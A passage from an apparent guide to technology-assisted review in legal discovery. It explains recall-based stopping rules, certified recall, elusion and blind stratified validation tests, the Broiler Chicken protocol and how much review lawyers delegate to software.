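Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, proposed using the model's probabilities to estimate recall:

estimated recall = sum of the probabilities of the reviewed documents / sum of the probabilities of all documents

Under the Quant rule, the team stops reviewing when estimated recall, the share of relevant documents found, reaches the target. Under QuantCI, the team waits until the lower end of the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval reaches the target. Neither rule requires reviewers to code extra documents.

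Suppose the reviewed documents' probabilities of being responsive add up to 800, and 40,000 unread documents have an average probability of 0.5 percent, which adds 200. Estimated recall is then 80 percent. If 1 percent of the unread documents are actually responsive, 400 remain and recall is about 67 percent. The estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of very small probabilities assigned to documents that nobody has checked.

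Yang and Lewis's team compared these rules with older ones on about 160,000 Reuters news articles. They simulated 450 reviews, using ten different seeds for each of 45 subjects and batches of 200 articles.

| Stopping rule | Typical error, 70% target | Cost, 70% target | Typical error, 90% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First batch at or below 10% richness | 50 | 13.7 | 63 | 10.3 |
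| Same, after waiting three more batches | 35 | 5.2 | 42 | 3.6 |
| "2399" | 26 | 3.8 | 30 | 3.4 |
| Knee | 18 | 2.4 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Quant | 27 | 2.9 | 22 | 2.8 |
| QuantCI | 21 | 2.4 | 14 | 3.4 |

*Typical error is the root mean square gap between actual recall and the target, in percentage points. Cost is a multiple of the least possible reading. For reviews that stopped too early, it includes the further reading needed to reach the target.*

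Stopping at the first poor batch was by far the worst choice. Waiting for three more batches helped, but average recall was still only 67 percent. The knee method and QuantCI did much better, though their typical error of 14 to 21 points is too large to support a claim that a particular review found 80 percent of the relevant documents.

Quant overestimated the number of relevant articles left unread on easy subjects, so the review ran too long. On hard subjects it underestimated the number, and the review stopped early. On the scientific reviews, Bron and colleagues found that Quant with a 70 percent target stopped at an average recall of 98 percent. With a 95 percent target, the version that uses a confidence interval never stopped before reviewers had read everything.

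### An estimate borrowed from ecology

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they see the same individuals. If they have seen most of the animals they found only once, they have probably missed many others, but if they keep seeing the same ones, few are left to find.

Bron's team applied this to document review by running five rankers side by side. Four used different learning algorithms, and the fifth picked documents at random. Each kept its own record of the relevant documents it had proposed, though a person coded each document only once. Chao's estimator, named after the statistician who devised it, then gives

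estimated number missed = f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of relevant documents that exactly one ranker has found and f₂ the number that exactly two have found.

In one example, the collection held 2,481 documents, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 coding decisions, the rankers had found 92 of them, 40 by one ranker only and 33 by two. The formula gives 1,600/66, or about 24 missed documents, for an estimated total of 116. This is close to the actual 120, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 103 to 145, so estimated recall could be anywhere from 63 to 89 percent.

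The researchers ran the method 30 times on each of the 94 collections. With a 95 percent recall target, a cautious version that used the upper end of the interval averaged 95.9 percent recall, but only 70 percent of its runs reached the target. The version that used the point estimate alone reached it in 10 percent of runs. A party runs its review once, so the share of runs that succeeded matters more to it than the average.

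The cautious version also required people to read 40 percent of the documents on average, compared with 22 percent for AutoTAR if it had stopped at the ideal point. Part of the difference arises because the five rankers find relevant documents less efficiently than AutoTAR does. All four learning algorithms used the same kind of word features, so they may all miss a document written in unusual language, in which case it would not affect the counts. A team can use the method only if its software lets it change how documents are selected, and most commercial products do not allow this.

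### Counting processes and learned rules

A counting process is a mathematical model of how often events occur, such as customers arriving at a shop. In document review, the event is meeting a relevant document on the way down the ranking. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, describe the procedure:

1. Reviewers read the top 2.5 percent of the ranking.
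2. The software measures how common relevant documents are at different ranks and fits a falling curve to the results.
3. It extends the curve over the unread documents and adds up the number of relevant ones it predicts.
4. If the documents already found are enough to meet the target with 95 percent confidence, the team stops. Otherwise reviewers read another 2.5 percent and the software repeats the calculation.

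The curve can be inaccurate when it is fitted only to the top of the ranking. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson therefore trained a classifier on the coded documents and fitted the curve to both those documents and the classifier's predictions for the unread ones. On the Enron emails, with a 90 percent recall target, this reduced reading from 42.5 to 8.8 percent of the collection while still achieving 97 percent recall. However, recall fell to 79 percent when the classifier did not correct for the rarity of relevant documents.

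A later paper, *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025), trained a neural network to decide when to stop. Each ranking was split into 100 batches, and the network chose after each one whether to stop. It received the highest reward for stopping exactly where recall reached the target, and less the further it stopped from that point in either direction. If recall reached the target at batch 40, stopping at batch 20 or batch 70 received half the maximum reward.

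| Collection | Counting process with classifier: topics that reached 90% recall | Share read | Neural network: topics that reached 90% recall | Share read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enron emails | 100% | 8.8% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Florida governor's emails | 100% | 2.8% | 94% | 1.0% |
| Reuters news | 96% | 3.8% | 64% | 1.8% |
| Medical reviews, 2018 | 100% | 13.7% | 70% | 7.3% |
| Medical reviews, 2019 | 100% | 22.1% | 70% | 5.6% |

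The counting process nearly always reached the target, but largely by overshooting it. Even with the target lowered to 70 percent, it found an average of at least 96 percent of the relevant documents in every collection. The neural network stopped much closer to the target and often fell short of it. The Enron figure covers only two topics, so 50 percent means one of them failed.

Lawyers can make the network stop later by changing its reward. With the standard reward, a version without classifier predictions stopped on the Enron topics at 50 percent recall, after 1 percent of the collection had been reviewed. With a heavier penalty for stopping early, it reached 99.8 percent recall, after 20 percent of the collection. The network must also be trained on finished reviews. For the tests on both email collections, it was trained on other topics from the same emails, but a firm that has just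 received a new client's files has no finished reviews of those files to use.

### Certified recall

None of these rules guarantees a given level of recall in a particular review. Lewis, Yang and Frieder derived a rule that does so with a stated level of confidence, provided the team draws a random sample and fixes the rule in advance.

Suppose the sample contains 14 responsive documents. The team does not tell the software or the reviewers which documents these are, and continues the ordinary review until it has found all 14. The team can then be 95 percent confident that recall is at least 80 percent. The review can stop short of 80 percent only if all 14 are among the first 80 percent of responsive documents it finds. The probability of that is 0.8 to the 14th power, or about 0.044. With 13 documents it would be about 0.055, slightly above the 0.05 limit for 95 percent confidence.

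Checking after every batch does not bias the result here, because the calculation applies to the moment when the fourteenth document is found, no matter how many times the team has checked before. Drawing a new sample because the first is taking too long would bring the bias back.

A larger sample lets the team leave some of its documents unfound. For a sample with r responsive documents, a recall target t and a confidence level 1 − α, the team stops at the jth one, where j is the smallest whole number that satisfies

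Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 1 − α

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. The left side is the probability that fewer than j of the sample documents lie in the first fraction t of the line. For r = j = 14 and t = 0.8, this probability is 1 − 0.044 = 0.956.

Bron's team checked this arithmetic by testing Cormack and Grossman's earlier Target rule, which uses the same idea but requires the review to find all ten documents in a sample. In theory, 97 percent of runs should reach 70 percent recall and 89 percent should reach 80 percent. The actual figures were 97 and 90 percent.

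The recall guarantee counts a relevant document as found once a reviewer has opened it, even if the reviewer then codes it non-responsive. In Cormack and Grossman's 2017 simulations, such coding reduced recall far more than the ranking did. Certified recall therefore describes the search, and the final production needs a separate test. The guarantee also excludes documents that arrive after the team has drawn the sample, because the sample has to cover the whole collection.

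The countdown method, a popular alternative, uses a random sample less safely. The team estimates the total number of responsive documents from the sample and stops when it has found the desired share of that estimate. If a sample of 1,000 from a collection of 100,000 contains 10 responsive documents, the estimated total is 1,000, and a team aiming for 80 percent stops after finding 800. But the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 480 to 1,830. If it is 700, the team will read the entire collection without reaching 800, and if it is 1,800, the team will stop at 44 percent recall.

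### Why a larger sample can cost less

If 1 percent of the collection is responsive, a sample must include about 1,400 documents to contain 14 responsive ones. Fourteen is the fewest responsive documents that can certify 80 percent recall at this confidence level, but the review will usually go well past 80 percent. The last of 14 random points on a line lies, on average, 14/15 of the way along, so average recall at the stopping point is about 93 percent.

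| Responsive documents in sample | Number the review must find | Average recall at the stopping point | Sample size at 1% richness |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 21 | 21 | 95% | 2,100 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

*Every row certifies at least 80 percent recall at 95 percent confidence.*

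Those extra points of recall take a lot of reviewing because responsive documents are sparse by then. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 responsive ones, and that late in the review one document in 50 is responsive. Going from 88 to 93 percent recall means finding 500 more responsive documents, which requires reviewing about 25,000. Using a sample with 50 responsive documents instead of 14 requires coding only 3,600 more. The larger sample also almost never causes a review to continue past 99 percent recall because the last responsive document in the sample ranks very low, which happens in about one review in eight with 14.

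The sample size needs some care. In the row for 21 documents, the review still has to find every one, so the team has to draw a larger sample and then also read further. With 22, the review can miss one, which also protects against coding mistakes. If an expert wrongly codes a lunch invitation as responsive, a team that must find all 14 documents may have to read most of the collection to reach it.

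Lewis and colleagues tested the rule on nine subjects from the Reuters collection, drawing 100 samples of each size, measured by the number of relevant articles. On one difficult subject, the worst sample with 14 relevant articles led to 152,324 documents being reviewed in total, nearly the whole collection. Samples with 129 relevant articles gave the lowest worst-case total. For articles about Algeria, which made up only 0.24 percent of the collection, the smallest sample required the least reviewing overall. Finding each relevant article for the sample meant reading about 410 others, while the review found every relevant article within 6,400 documents, so stopping late could not add much work.

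Apart from review costs, a litigant may also dislike overshooting because it means handing over more documents than required. Lewis and colleagues point out that a party obliged to hand over 80 percent of its responsive documents, and reluctant to hand over any, is not better off when its vendor delivers 90 percent.

### The proportionality case for stopping

Without relying on a recall target, a party can also argue for stopping because the remaining responsive documents are few, repeat what it has already found, and matter little, so finding them is not worth the expense. The party can easily document that few remain. At a richness of 2 percent and a review cost of £5 a document, each further responsive document costs £250 to find.

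The argument that a search may miss some documents and still find the facts in them, because several documents often contain the same fact, comes mainly from Herbert Roitblat. Roitblat, a search scientist, argues that discovery is meant to obtain information rather than documents. If a search has 80 percent recall and its misses are random, it has a 20 percent chance of missing a fact that appears in only one document. The chance is 4 percent for a fact in two documents and under 1 percent for a fact in three.

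Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, tested the idea on 1,676 social media posts that other researchers had classified as prejudiced remarks. An algorithm sorted the posts into 100 topics by their wording. When a simulated CAL review stopped at 81 percent recall, the posts it had found covered all 100 topics. But each topic had about 17 posts on average, so a search that found four-fifths of the posts was unlikely to miss many topics. A topic is also much broader than a fact. Among a thousand emails about payments to consultants, only one may give the reason for a particular payment.

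In a larger test, Roitblat (2022, *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*) randomly shuffled nearly 12 million web pages 2,000 times. In 95 percent of the shuffles, the first 18.4 percent of pages included all 64 topics. The rarest topic appeared on about 17 pages, so this test too left out information that exists in only one place. Roitblat also argues that the lawyers in the Blair and Maron experiment were satisfied because they already had the information they needed, but they had not seen what the searches missed.

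It is generous to assume that CAL misses relevant documents at random, because documents at the bottom of the ranking tend to use different words from those at the top. This difference also weakens the claim that relevant documents found late matter little. Many mention the subject only in passing, but short or evasive messages can also rank low.

Recent work on systematic reviews in medicine makes a stronger case for ignoring recall, though in a different setting from legal review. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied 135 questions about the accuracy of diagnostic tests. They stopped each search once the evidence put the test's accuracy clearly above or below a threshold. The conclusion matched the one from all the evidence in 97 percent of cases for one measure of accuracy and 93 percent for the other, although average recall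 was only 31 and 42 percent, respectively.

Their work on decision theory turns this into a general rule, which is to read the next document only if

probability that it provides relevant evidence × value of removing all uncertainty about the decision > cost of reading it

Weighing the value of further searching against its cost suits a patent examiner, who can reject an application after finding one earlier publication of the same invention. The examiner both searches and decides, so the benefit and cost of a good search fall on the same side. In discovery, the producing party pays for the search and its opponent benefits. Finding a damaging email hurts the producing party, so "value" has to mean value to the fair resolution of the case.

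### Who judges what is important

The requesting party can object that its opponent is deciding what matters. The producing party's lawyers have read the documents, know which ones hurt their case, and save money by stopping. They may also misjudge a document's importance in good faith because they do not know the other side's strategy. For example, an email that seems to repeat a known fact may show that a particular director knew it a month earlier. Roitblat himself describes a bribery case in which "chocolates" was a code word for bribes. Lawyers who had not yet worked that out would have seen only routine messages about chocolate.

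Supporters of stopping can reply that somebody always has to judge the value of unread documents, and that insisting on very high recall only hides this judgement. *FOMO* (2021) compares further searching to buying a lottery ticket that might pay nothing or might decide the case. On that comparison, the decision to continue should depend on the cost of further review and the chance of finding something important. The producing party also decides which documents are responsive, and discovery already allows this despite the same conflict of interest.

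This reply justifies letting the producing party make the first judgement, but not leaving it unchecked. The judgement is more credible if the party chose its stopping rule before it saw the results and can show what the last few batches contained. If the party has certified at least 80 percent recall, the dispute about importance is limited to documents beyond that point, and the opponent can press for more on a particular person or subject. If the party has no estimate of recall, it can say "few and unimportant" only about the documents it chose to read.

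## Testing what the review missed

After lawyers stop a review, they can sample the documents to estimate how complete and accurate it was, a step they call validation. A good test checks for responsive documents both among those nobody read and among those reviewers rejected.

Suppose a collection holds 500,000 documents. By the end of a CAL review, reviewers have coded 40,000 of them responsive and 20,000 non-responsive, leaving 440,000 unread. The lawyers want to know the recall. Harbison and colleagues describe two tests that lawyers typically use, and consider both flawed.

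### Comparing the result with an early estimate

One test starts before the review, when the team estimates the total number of responsive documents from a random sample of the whole collection, as in the countdown method. At the end of the review, the team estimates recall by dividing the number of documents coded responsive by that total. For example, if a lawyer finds 62 responsive documents in a sample of 1,000 from a collection of 500,000, the estimated total is 31,000. If the reviewers then code 40,000 documents responsive, the estimated recall is 129 percent.

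This impossible figure would most likely mean that the reviewers read the request more broadly than the lawyer did. Often the mismatch is harder to spot. Suppose the team had stopped at 70 percent of the estimate, after coding 21,700 documents as responsive. If the lawyer agreed with only 70 percent of those codes, the team would have found about 15,200 responsive documents by the lawyer's standard, or 49 percent of the estimated total.

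Because the sample is small, the true total could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 39,000. Harbison and colleagues conclude that a team relying on such an estimate makes a "largely arbitrary" decision about when to end the review.

### The elusion test

For an elusion test, the team samples the unread documents after the review. Suppose a lawyer reads 1,600 of them and finds 4 responsive. Elusion is then 0.25 percent, which implies 1,100 responsive documents among the 440,000. The usual calculation adds these to the documents coded responsive:

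estimated recall = 40,000 / (40,000 + 1,100) = 97 percent

The calculation assumes that all 40,000 "responsive" codes are correct, and it ignores the 20,000 documents that reviewers rejected. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) warns against the cruder mistake of subtracting elusion from 100 percent, which would give a recall of 99.75 percent in this example. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity.

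A sample with no responsive documents does not prove that none remain. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the sample size to give an upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, on the share of unread documents that are responsive. For a sample of 1,600 with none, the limit is 0.19 percent, or 825 of the 440,000 unread documents. Grossman and Cormack use a more cautious formula that gives 0.23 percent, or about 1,000 documents.

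*Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 federal case in Illinois, shows that a search can miss many relevant documents even when the elusion rate is tiny. Deal Genius had searched by keyword and had to test the documents its searches did not match. It found two relevant documents in a sample of almost 2,400, a rate of 0.08 percent, according to the law firm Sidley. Applied to about 660,000 documents, that rate implied that some 530 relevant ones remained. The production being checked contained 54 documents, according to FindLaw's copy of the decision.

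A further search found 28 documents, none of which had been in the sample. The special master thought this raised questions about the test's reliability. But a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 90 percent of the time, even if it was drawn perfectly.

Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend searching the excluded documents by keyword as well, much as an auditor looks at the accounts most likely to contain errors. This search can reveal a subject the review missed, but the documents it finds cannot be used to estimate recall because they are not a random sample.

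### The incentive to find nothing

Reviewers who read an elusion sample usually know that the documents come from the unread pile and that each one they code responsive lowers the recall figure. Harbison and colleagues argue that reviewers therefore apply a much stricter standard to the sample than they did during the review, whether or not they realise it. The recall calculation then uses a looser standard for the documents the review found than for those it missed.

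A few borderline decisions can substantially change estimated recall. In the example, each responsive document in the sample represents 275 unread documents. If the lawyer decides three of the four are not responsive after all, estimated recall rises from 97 to 99 percent. If reviewers had coded only 4,000 documents responsive instead of 40,000, the same three decisions would raise it from 78 to 94 percent.

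*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares people who judge such samples to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. A panel of 13 experts found that the horse answered correctly only when the questioner already knew the answer, because it was picking up cues from the questioner. Similarly, a reviewer who knows or can guess how a document was coded may lean towards that code without intending to.

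The parties may also disagree about how many documents in the elusion sample are relevant. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, describes a lawsuit in which the parties met several times without agreeing on the number. They resolved the dispute by agreeing that the defendants would do more review.

### A blind sample from every group

Grossman and Cormack's 2020 guide sets out a test that covers the reviewers' work as well as the ranking. It uses a stratified sample, meaning a separate random sample from each of several groups:

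1. The team divides the collection into documents coded responsive, documents coded non-responsive and documents never reviewed. Privileged documents count as responsive if they fall within a request. An attachment counts only if it is responsive in its own right.
2. It draws 400 documents from the first group, 400 from the second and 1,600 from the third.
3. It mixes all 2,400 together in random order and hides the earlier codes, the software's scores and the group each document came from.
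4. A lawyer who knows the case and the requests, but need not be a senior partner, codes every document.
5. The team multiplies the share judged responsive in each sample by the size of the group.

In the example, the blind judge finds 280, 40 and 4 responsive documents in the three samples.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Judged responsive | Estimated total responsive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
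| Coded responsive | 40,000 | 400 | 280 | 28,000 |
| Coded non-responsive | 20,000 | 400 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Never reviewed | 440,000 | 1,600 | 4 | 1,100 |
| Whole collection | 500,000 | 2,400 | 324 | 31,100 |

Estimated recall is 28,000 out of 31,100, or 90 percent. The elusion test gave an estimate of 97 percent from the same four unread documents. By the blind judge's standard, the review missed 3,100 responsive documents, including 2,000 that reviewers had read and rejected. Reading further down the ranking would not recover those 2,000, but reviewing the rejected documents again might. Estimated precision is 70 percent, so about 12,000 of the documents coded responsive are not responsive by the judge's standard.

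Blind judging also removes most of the incentive to be strict. If the judge had taken a narrower view throughout and accepted only 210, 30 and 3 documents, estimated recall would still be 90 percent, because the estimates of documents found and missed would fall by the same proportion. Recall calculated from elusion would rise to 98 percent, because only the estimate of missed documents would fall. In practice, borderline documents are probably more common among the rejected and unread documents, so a strict judge may still raise estimated recall a little.

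The lawyers should also read the 44 missed documents in the samples. These may be copies of emails already produced, or they may all concern a subject the reviewers misunderstood. Grossman and Cormack consider a review deficient if it leaves out a distinct and important kind of document, whatever its recall. The team can use the missed documents to train the software and resume the review. It then needs a new sample, though a review that is tested repeatedly may pass by luck.

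Ahmadia and colleagues also favour blind judging but recommend a second pass, in which the judge sees the original codes and reconsiders any disagreements. This can correct real mistakes, but it also brings back the incentive that blinding removed. In the example, recall would rise from 90 to 96 percent if the judge settled half of the disagreements in the review's favour. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging every change, which would let the lawyers report recall before and after the second pass.

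### How precise the estimate is

The number of responsive documents among the unread is the least certain part of the estimate, because it depends on only four responsive documents found in a sample of 1,600. The exact binomial method calculates which true rates could plausibly have produced that count. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.64 percent, or roughly 300 to 2,800 of the 440,000 unread documents. If the other two estimates stay fixed, recall could be from 85 to 92 percent. Including the sampling error in the other two groups widens the range only slightly, to about 85 to 93 percent.

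The same interval puts the elusion test's recall between 93 and 99 percent, a range that excludes 90 percent. A confidence interval accounts only for the chance involved in drawing a sample, not for leaving out the rejected documents or for a judge who applies a different standard from the reviewers.

Lawyers often describe a sample of about 2,400 documents as accurate to "plus or minus 2 percent". The figure comes from a standard formula for estimating a share of a population, in the worst case where that share is one half:

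sample size = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

The margin of error is two percentage points of the population sampled. For the 440,000 unread documents, that is 8,800 documents either way, eight times the estimated number of responsive ones. The exact interval is much narrower because so few documents in the sample were responsive. Neither margin applies directly to recall, so a reader who sees "90 percent recall, plus or minus 2 percent" will wrongly think that true recall lies between 88 and 92 percent.

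The margin of error in a recall estimate depends mainly on how many responsive documents the sample contains. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that a margin of five points requires about 385 responsive documents, though many lawyers mistake 385 for the size of the whole sample. By the same formula, a margin of two points requires about 2,400 responsive documents. At the example's richness of 6.2 percent, finding that many would take a simple random sample of nearly 39,000 documents. If the lawyers already knew that recall was close to 90 percent, a sample of about 14,000 would be enough.

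Published recall estimates can have wide intervals. Cormack and Grossman report a 95 percent interval of 77.9 to 94.2 percent for aiR's recall in the 2026 opioid comparison. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 2 percent of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, are responsive. A sample of 1,500 documents classified as non-responsive contains 10 responsive ones, which puts recall at 67 percent with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. Even this interval is too narrow, because they treat the total of 10,000 as exact when it is also an estimate from a sample.

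They recommend a simple random sample of the whole collection for most reviews because stratified sampling adds complexity. In this matter, the two methods would be almost equally precise. A simple sample of 2,400 would contain about 149 responsive documents, 134 of which the review had found, and the interval for recall would run from about 84 to 94 percent. But it would include only about 96 of the documents that reviewers rejected, compared with 400 in the stratified sample. The stratified sample is therefore more useful for finding out whether the reviewers or the ranking caused the losses.

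Larger samples give more precise estimates but require people to review many more documents. In Grossman and Cormack's protocol, quadrupling the two samples of 400 halves their margin of error from 5 points to 2.5. Doubling the sample of 1,600 halves the upper limit after a clean result, from 0.23 to 0.12 percent.

### Losses at each stage

End-to-end recall, the recall of the whole process, is the product of the recall at each stage, as in the earlier examples of keyword culling. In the example, the ranking put 30,000 of the 31,100 responsive documents in front of a reviewer, or 96 percent. The reviewers recognised 28,000 of those as responsive, or 93 percent. End-to-end recall was therefore 28,000 of 31,100, or 90 percent.

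The loss is larger when each stage is weaker. If keyword searches, ranking and reviewers each find 70 percent of the responsive documents that reach them, the whole process finds 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, of all responsive documents.

Suppose lawyers had used a keyword search to choose the 500,000 documents from a larger collection, and the search had matched 70 percent of the responsive ones. The whole collection would then have contained about 44,400 responsive documents, and end-to-end recall would be 63 percent. A blind test of the 500,000 would still show 90 percent recall. To detect the loss, Grossman and Cormack's protocol adds a fourth sample of 1,600 documents from those the keyword search excluded, bringing the total sample to 4,000.

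Courts can confuse the recall of one stage with that of the whole process. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2013 decision in litigation over Biomet hip implants, in which the court concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". The keyword search had an estimated recall of about 60 percent, and the ranking and human review that followed could only have lowered the recall of the whole process.

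### What 70 percent recall means

Many lawyers treat 70 percent recall as a pass mark. Grossman and Cormack trace the figure to research that also underlies their rule of thumb. Under that rule, a second competent team will confirm at most about 70 percent of the documents the first team coded "responsive". A recall estimate of 70 percent is therefore consistent with a careful manual review, provided that whoever judges the documents in the test is independent and the test covers the whole review process.

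A recall figure means much less without those conditions. A production identical to the judge's coding would have 100 percent recall by the judge's standard. If the party withheld 30 percent of those responsive documents, recall would still be 70 percent. A second, independent expert might find that the judge's coding had captured only 70 percent of the responsive documents, so the reduced production's recall by that expert's standard would be 49 percent.

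The standard used to judge a review affects its measured recall and precision, even when everyone involved is competent. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a single expert who read everything would achieve about 65 percent recall and precision when judged by a second expert. If three experts decided each document by majority vote, both figures might rise to about 75 percent.

Reports of recall should also include precision. Grossman and Cormack note that in litigation over domestic airline travel, one defendant's production had 97 percent recall but only 17 percent precision. Only about 600,000 of its 3.5 million documents were responsive, so the requesting party had to find them among about 2.9 million others.

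Grossman and Cormack consider recall of 70 to 80 percent reasonable when an independent lawyer judges a blind sample of the whole process and finds that nothing new or important is missing. Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed target because the appropriate recall depends on the case. Under either position, a review with 65 percent recall could be adequate and one with 85 percent could be inadequate.

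### Recall tests in the Irish litigation

The Irish insurance project tested recall in several ways on the same reviews. For six of its ten categories, Harbison and colleagues compared a leading commercial tool with Grossman and Cormack's CAL software. They sampled the relevant documents found with each tool, those reviewers had mislabelled, and those nobody had reviewed. Each tool's recall was its share of all the relevant documents in the samples, including those found only with the other tool.

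They also ran the commercial tool's own elusion test twice for each category. The pair of barristers who had done the review judged one test, and a different pair judged the other.

| Category | Comparative test | Elusion test, same reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73 | 94 | 94 |
| 5 | 25 | 40 | 32 |
| 6 | – | 98 | 100 |
| 7 | 43 | 67 | 93 |
| 9 | 59 | 91 | 40 |
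| 10 | – | 89 | 15 |

*Figures are estimated recall for the commercial tool, in percent. Dashes mark categories without a comparative test.*

Across the six categories with a comparative test, average recall was 57 percent by that test. By the elusion test, it was 70 percent with the original reviewers and 69 percent with different ones. The elusion tests usually gave higher estimates, but in category 4, which is not in the table, the original reviewers' elusion test gave 40 percent and the comparative test gave 54 percent.

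Using different reviewers did not reliably lower the estimate. Their estimate was higher than the original reviewers' in six of the ten categories, the same in one and lower in three. A reviewer from outside the original pair who is not blinded still knows that the documents come from an elusion sample and that finding few relevant ones will make the result look better, so part of the problem remains.

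In category 6, both pairs found almost nothing relevant in the unread documents, so estimated recall was 98 and 100 percent. Harbison and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous definition of relevance, which let the judges justify rejecting nearly every document in the sample. In category 10, changing the judges reduced estimated recall from 89 to 15 percent. Sampling error may account for part of the gap, but a lawyer who ran only the first test would have reported an excellent result.

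Nobody knows the true recall in any of these categories. Harbison and colleagues describe the comparative test as "still flawed" but much more reliable than the elusion tests. Two of them developed the software that outscored the commercial tool in all six comparative tests, so they had an interest in that method. The large differences between the two elusion tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the comparative test being right.

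### Comparing a review with manual review

Because all reviewers make mistakes, a recall figure is more useful with a benchmark. In their 2020 guide, Grossman and Cormack suggest giving the same blind sample to two independent, equally qualified teams. One team's coding becomes the standard, and the other's is a control that shows how well people would have done by reading every document.

In the example, recall was 90 percent by the first team's standard. The review did better than manual reading probably would have if the control team recognises 75 percent of the documents that the first team judged responsive, and worse if it recognises 95 percent. This gives the lawyers a benchmark from their own case, so they do not need to rely on the 70 percent figure from other people's experiments. The method requires a second reading of all 2,400 documents, and Grossman and Cormack knew of nobody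 who had used it by 2020.

*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two designs, illustrated with the Irish litigation. Both build blind judgements into the review and compare its recall with what exhaustive manual review would have achieved. They are meant to avoid a circular test, in which the same coding decisions train the software, determine when to stop and then serve as evidence that the review was complete. Either method must have a fair chance of showing higher recall, which is impossible if the coding from one of them is also the standard.

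A test at the end of a case cannot replace research on the tool beforehand. For the 2016 Text Retrieval Conference, six professional reviewers worked for six weeks to produce nearly complete coding for 34 topics, far more than a litigant could afford for one request. Grossman and Cormack recommend that lawyers try a tool on a collection coded this thoroughly, or on documents they have already coded carefully from an old case. They compare testing the tool first and its results later to choosing a surgical procedure with a proven record and still examining the patient afterwards.

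### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a blind stratified test in January 2018. Maura Grossman, the special master in the case, signed the order, and the 2020 protocol is adapted from it. The test applied to every party that produced documents, including those that used only manual review.

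| Sample drawn from | 2018 order, with TAR | 2018 order, manual review | 2020 protocol, with TAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents coded responsive | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Documents coded non-responsive | 500 | 2,500 | 400 |
| Documents that TAR excluded from review | 2,000 | – | 1,600 |
| Documents excluded by keyword | – | – | 1,600, if used |

The producing party had to run the test once it reasonably believed it had identified substantially all responsive, non-privileged documents. A lawyer who knew the case and the requests then coded the 3,000 mixed documents without knowing their previous coding or which group each came from. The party calculated recall by the method shown above, using the larger samples. A party that considered the samples too burdensome could ask its opponent, and then the special master, for smaller ones.

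The party then had to give its opponent and the special master the recall calculation and a table of all 3,000 documents. The table listed each document's identification number, the sample it came from and the judge's decisions on responsiveness and privilege. The party also had to hand over copies of any responsive, non-privileged documents in the sample that it had not already produced or identified for production. This let the opponent see examples of what the review had missed.

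The two sides had to discuss whether the recall estimate and the number and nature of the missed documents showed that the review was substantially complete. If the review had missed many responsive documents that were neither marginal nor duplicates, the party had to continue it and repeat the test as needed. The special master would settle any disagreement, and either side could then go to the court. The order described recall of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but stated that recall alone was not decisive.

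One weakness of the order was that it allowed the expert to be a lawyer who had worked on the original review. Hiding the codes reduces that lawyer's bias, but the lawyer may remember some documents and is likely to repeat any misreading of the request from the first round. A lawyer from outside the review team would be a better choice.

Under the order, the collection also counted as complete after keyword searches and other culling, so the test could not detect responsive documents lost at that stage. Before the review, the requesting party could ask that the email of a limited number of people go to TAR without keyword culling. The search terms could still remove responsive documents from everyone else's files without affecting the recall estimate.

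## Who decides on each document, the reviewer or the software

A responsive document can stay out of a production because a reviewer rejected it, or because the software ranked it too low for anyone to read. In some reviews the software also selects documents for production, and they go to the opposing party without anyone reading them first. Lawyers choose how many of these decisions to leave to the software.

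### Degrees of delegation

Lawyers delegate least when the software only sets the order of review and people still read every document. A poor ranking then wastes reviewers' time but doesn't exclude any documents from review.

Ordinary CAL goes further, because the review stops before the end of the list. In the earlier example of 500,000 documents, people read 60,000, so nobody made a decision about the other 440,000, or 88 percent of the collection. The lawyers chose how far down the list to read, but the software's ranking determined which documents fell below that point and went unread. A lawyer can still truthfully tell a court that a person approved every document in the production.

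| Arrangement | Who rules a document out | Who approves it for production |
|---|---|---|
| Software orders the queue, people read everything | A reviewer | A reviewer |
| Ordinary CAL | A reviewer, or the software if the document ranks below the stopping point | A reviewer |
| A trained model classifies the collection | The software | The software |
| A language model classifies from written instructions | The software | The software |

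Cormack and Grossman call a review filtered if a person must confirm each document the software selects, and unfiltered if the software's selection is final. The last two rows describe unfiltered review, but lawyers can add human confirmation to either. If reviewers read everything a language model selects, they delegate about as much as in ordinary CAL.

A filtered review produces a document only if both the software and the reviewer accept it, so adding the reviewer as a filter can never raise recall. It usually raises precision, because reviewers remove some of the documents the software wrongly chose.

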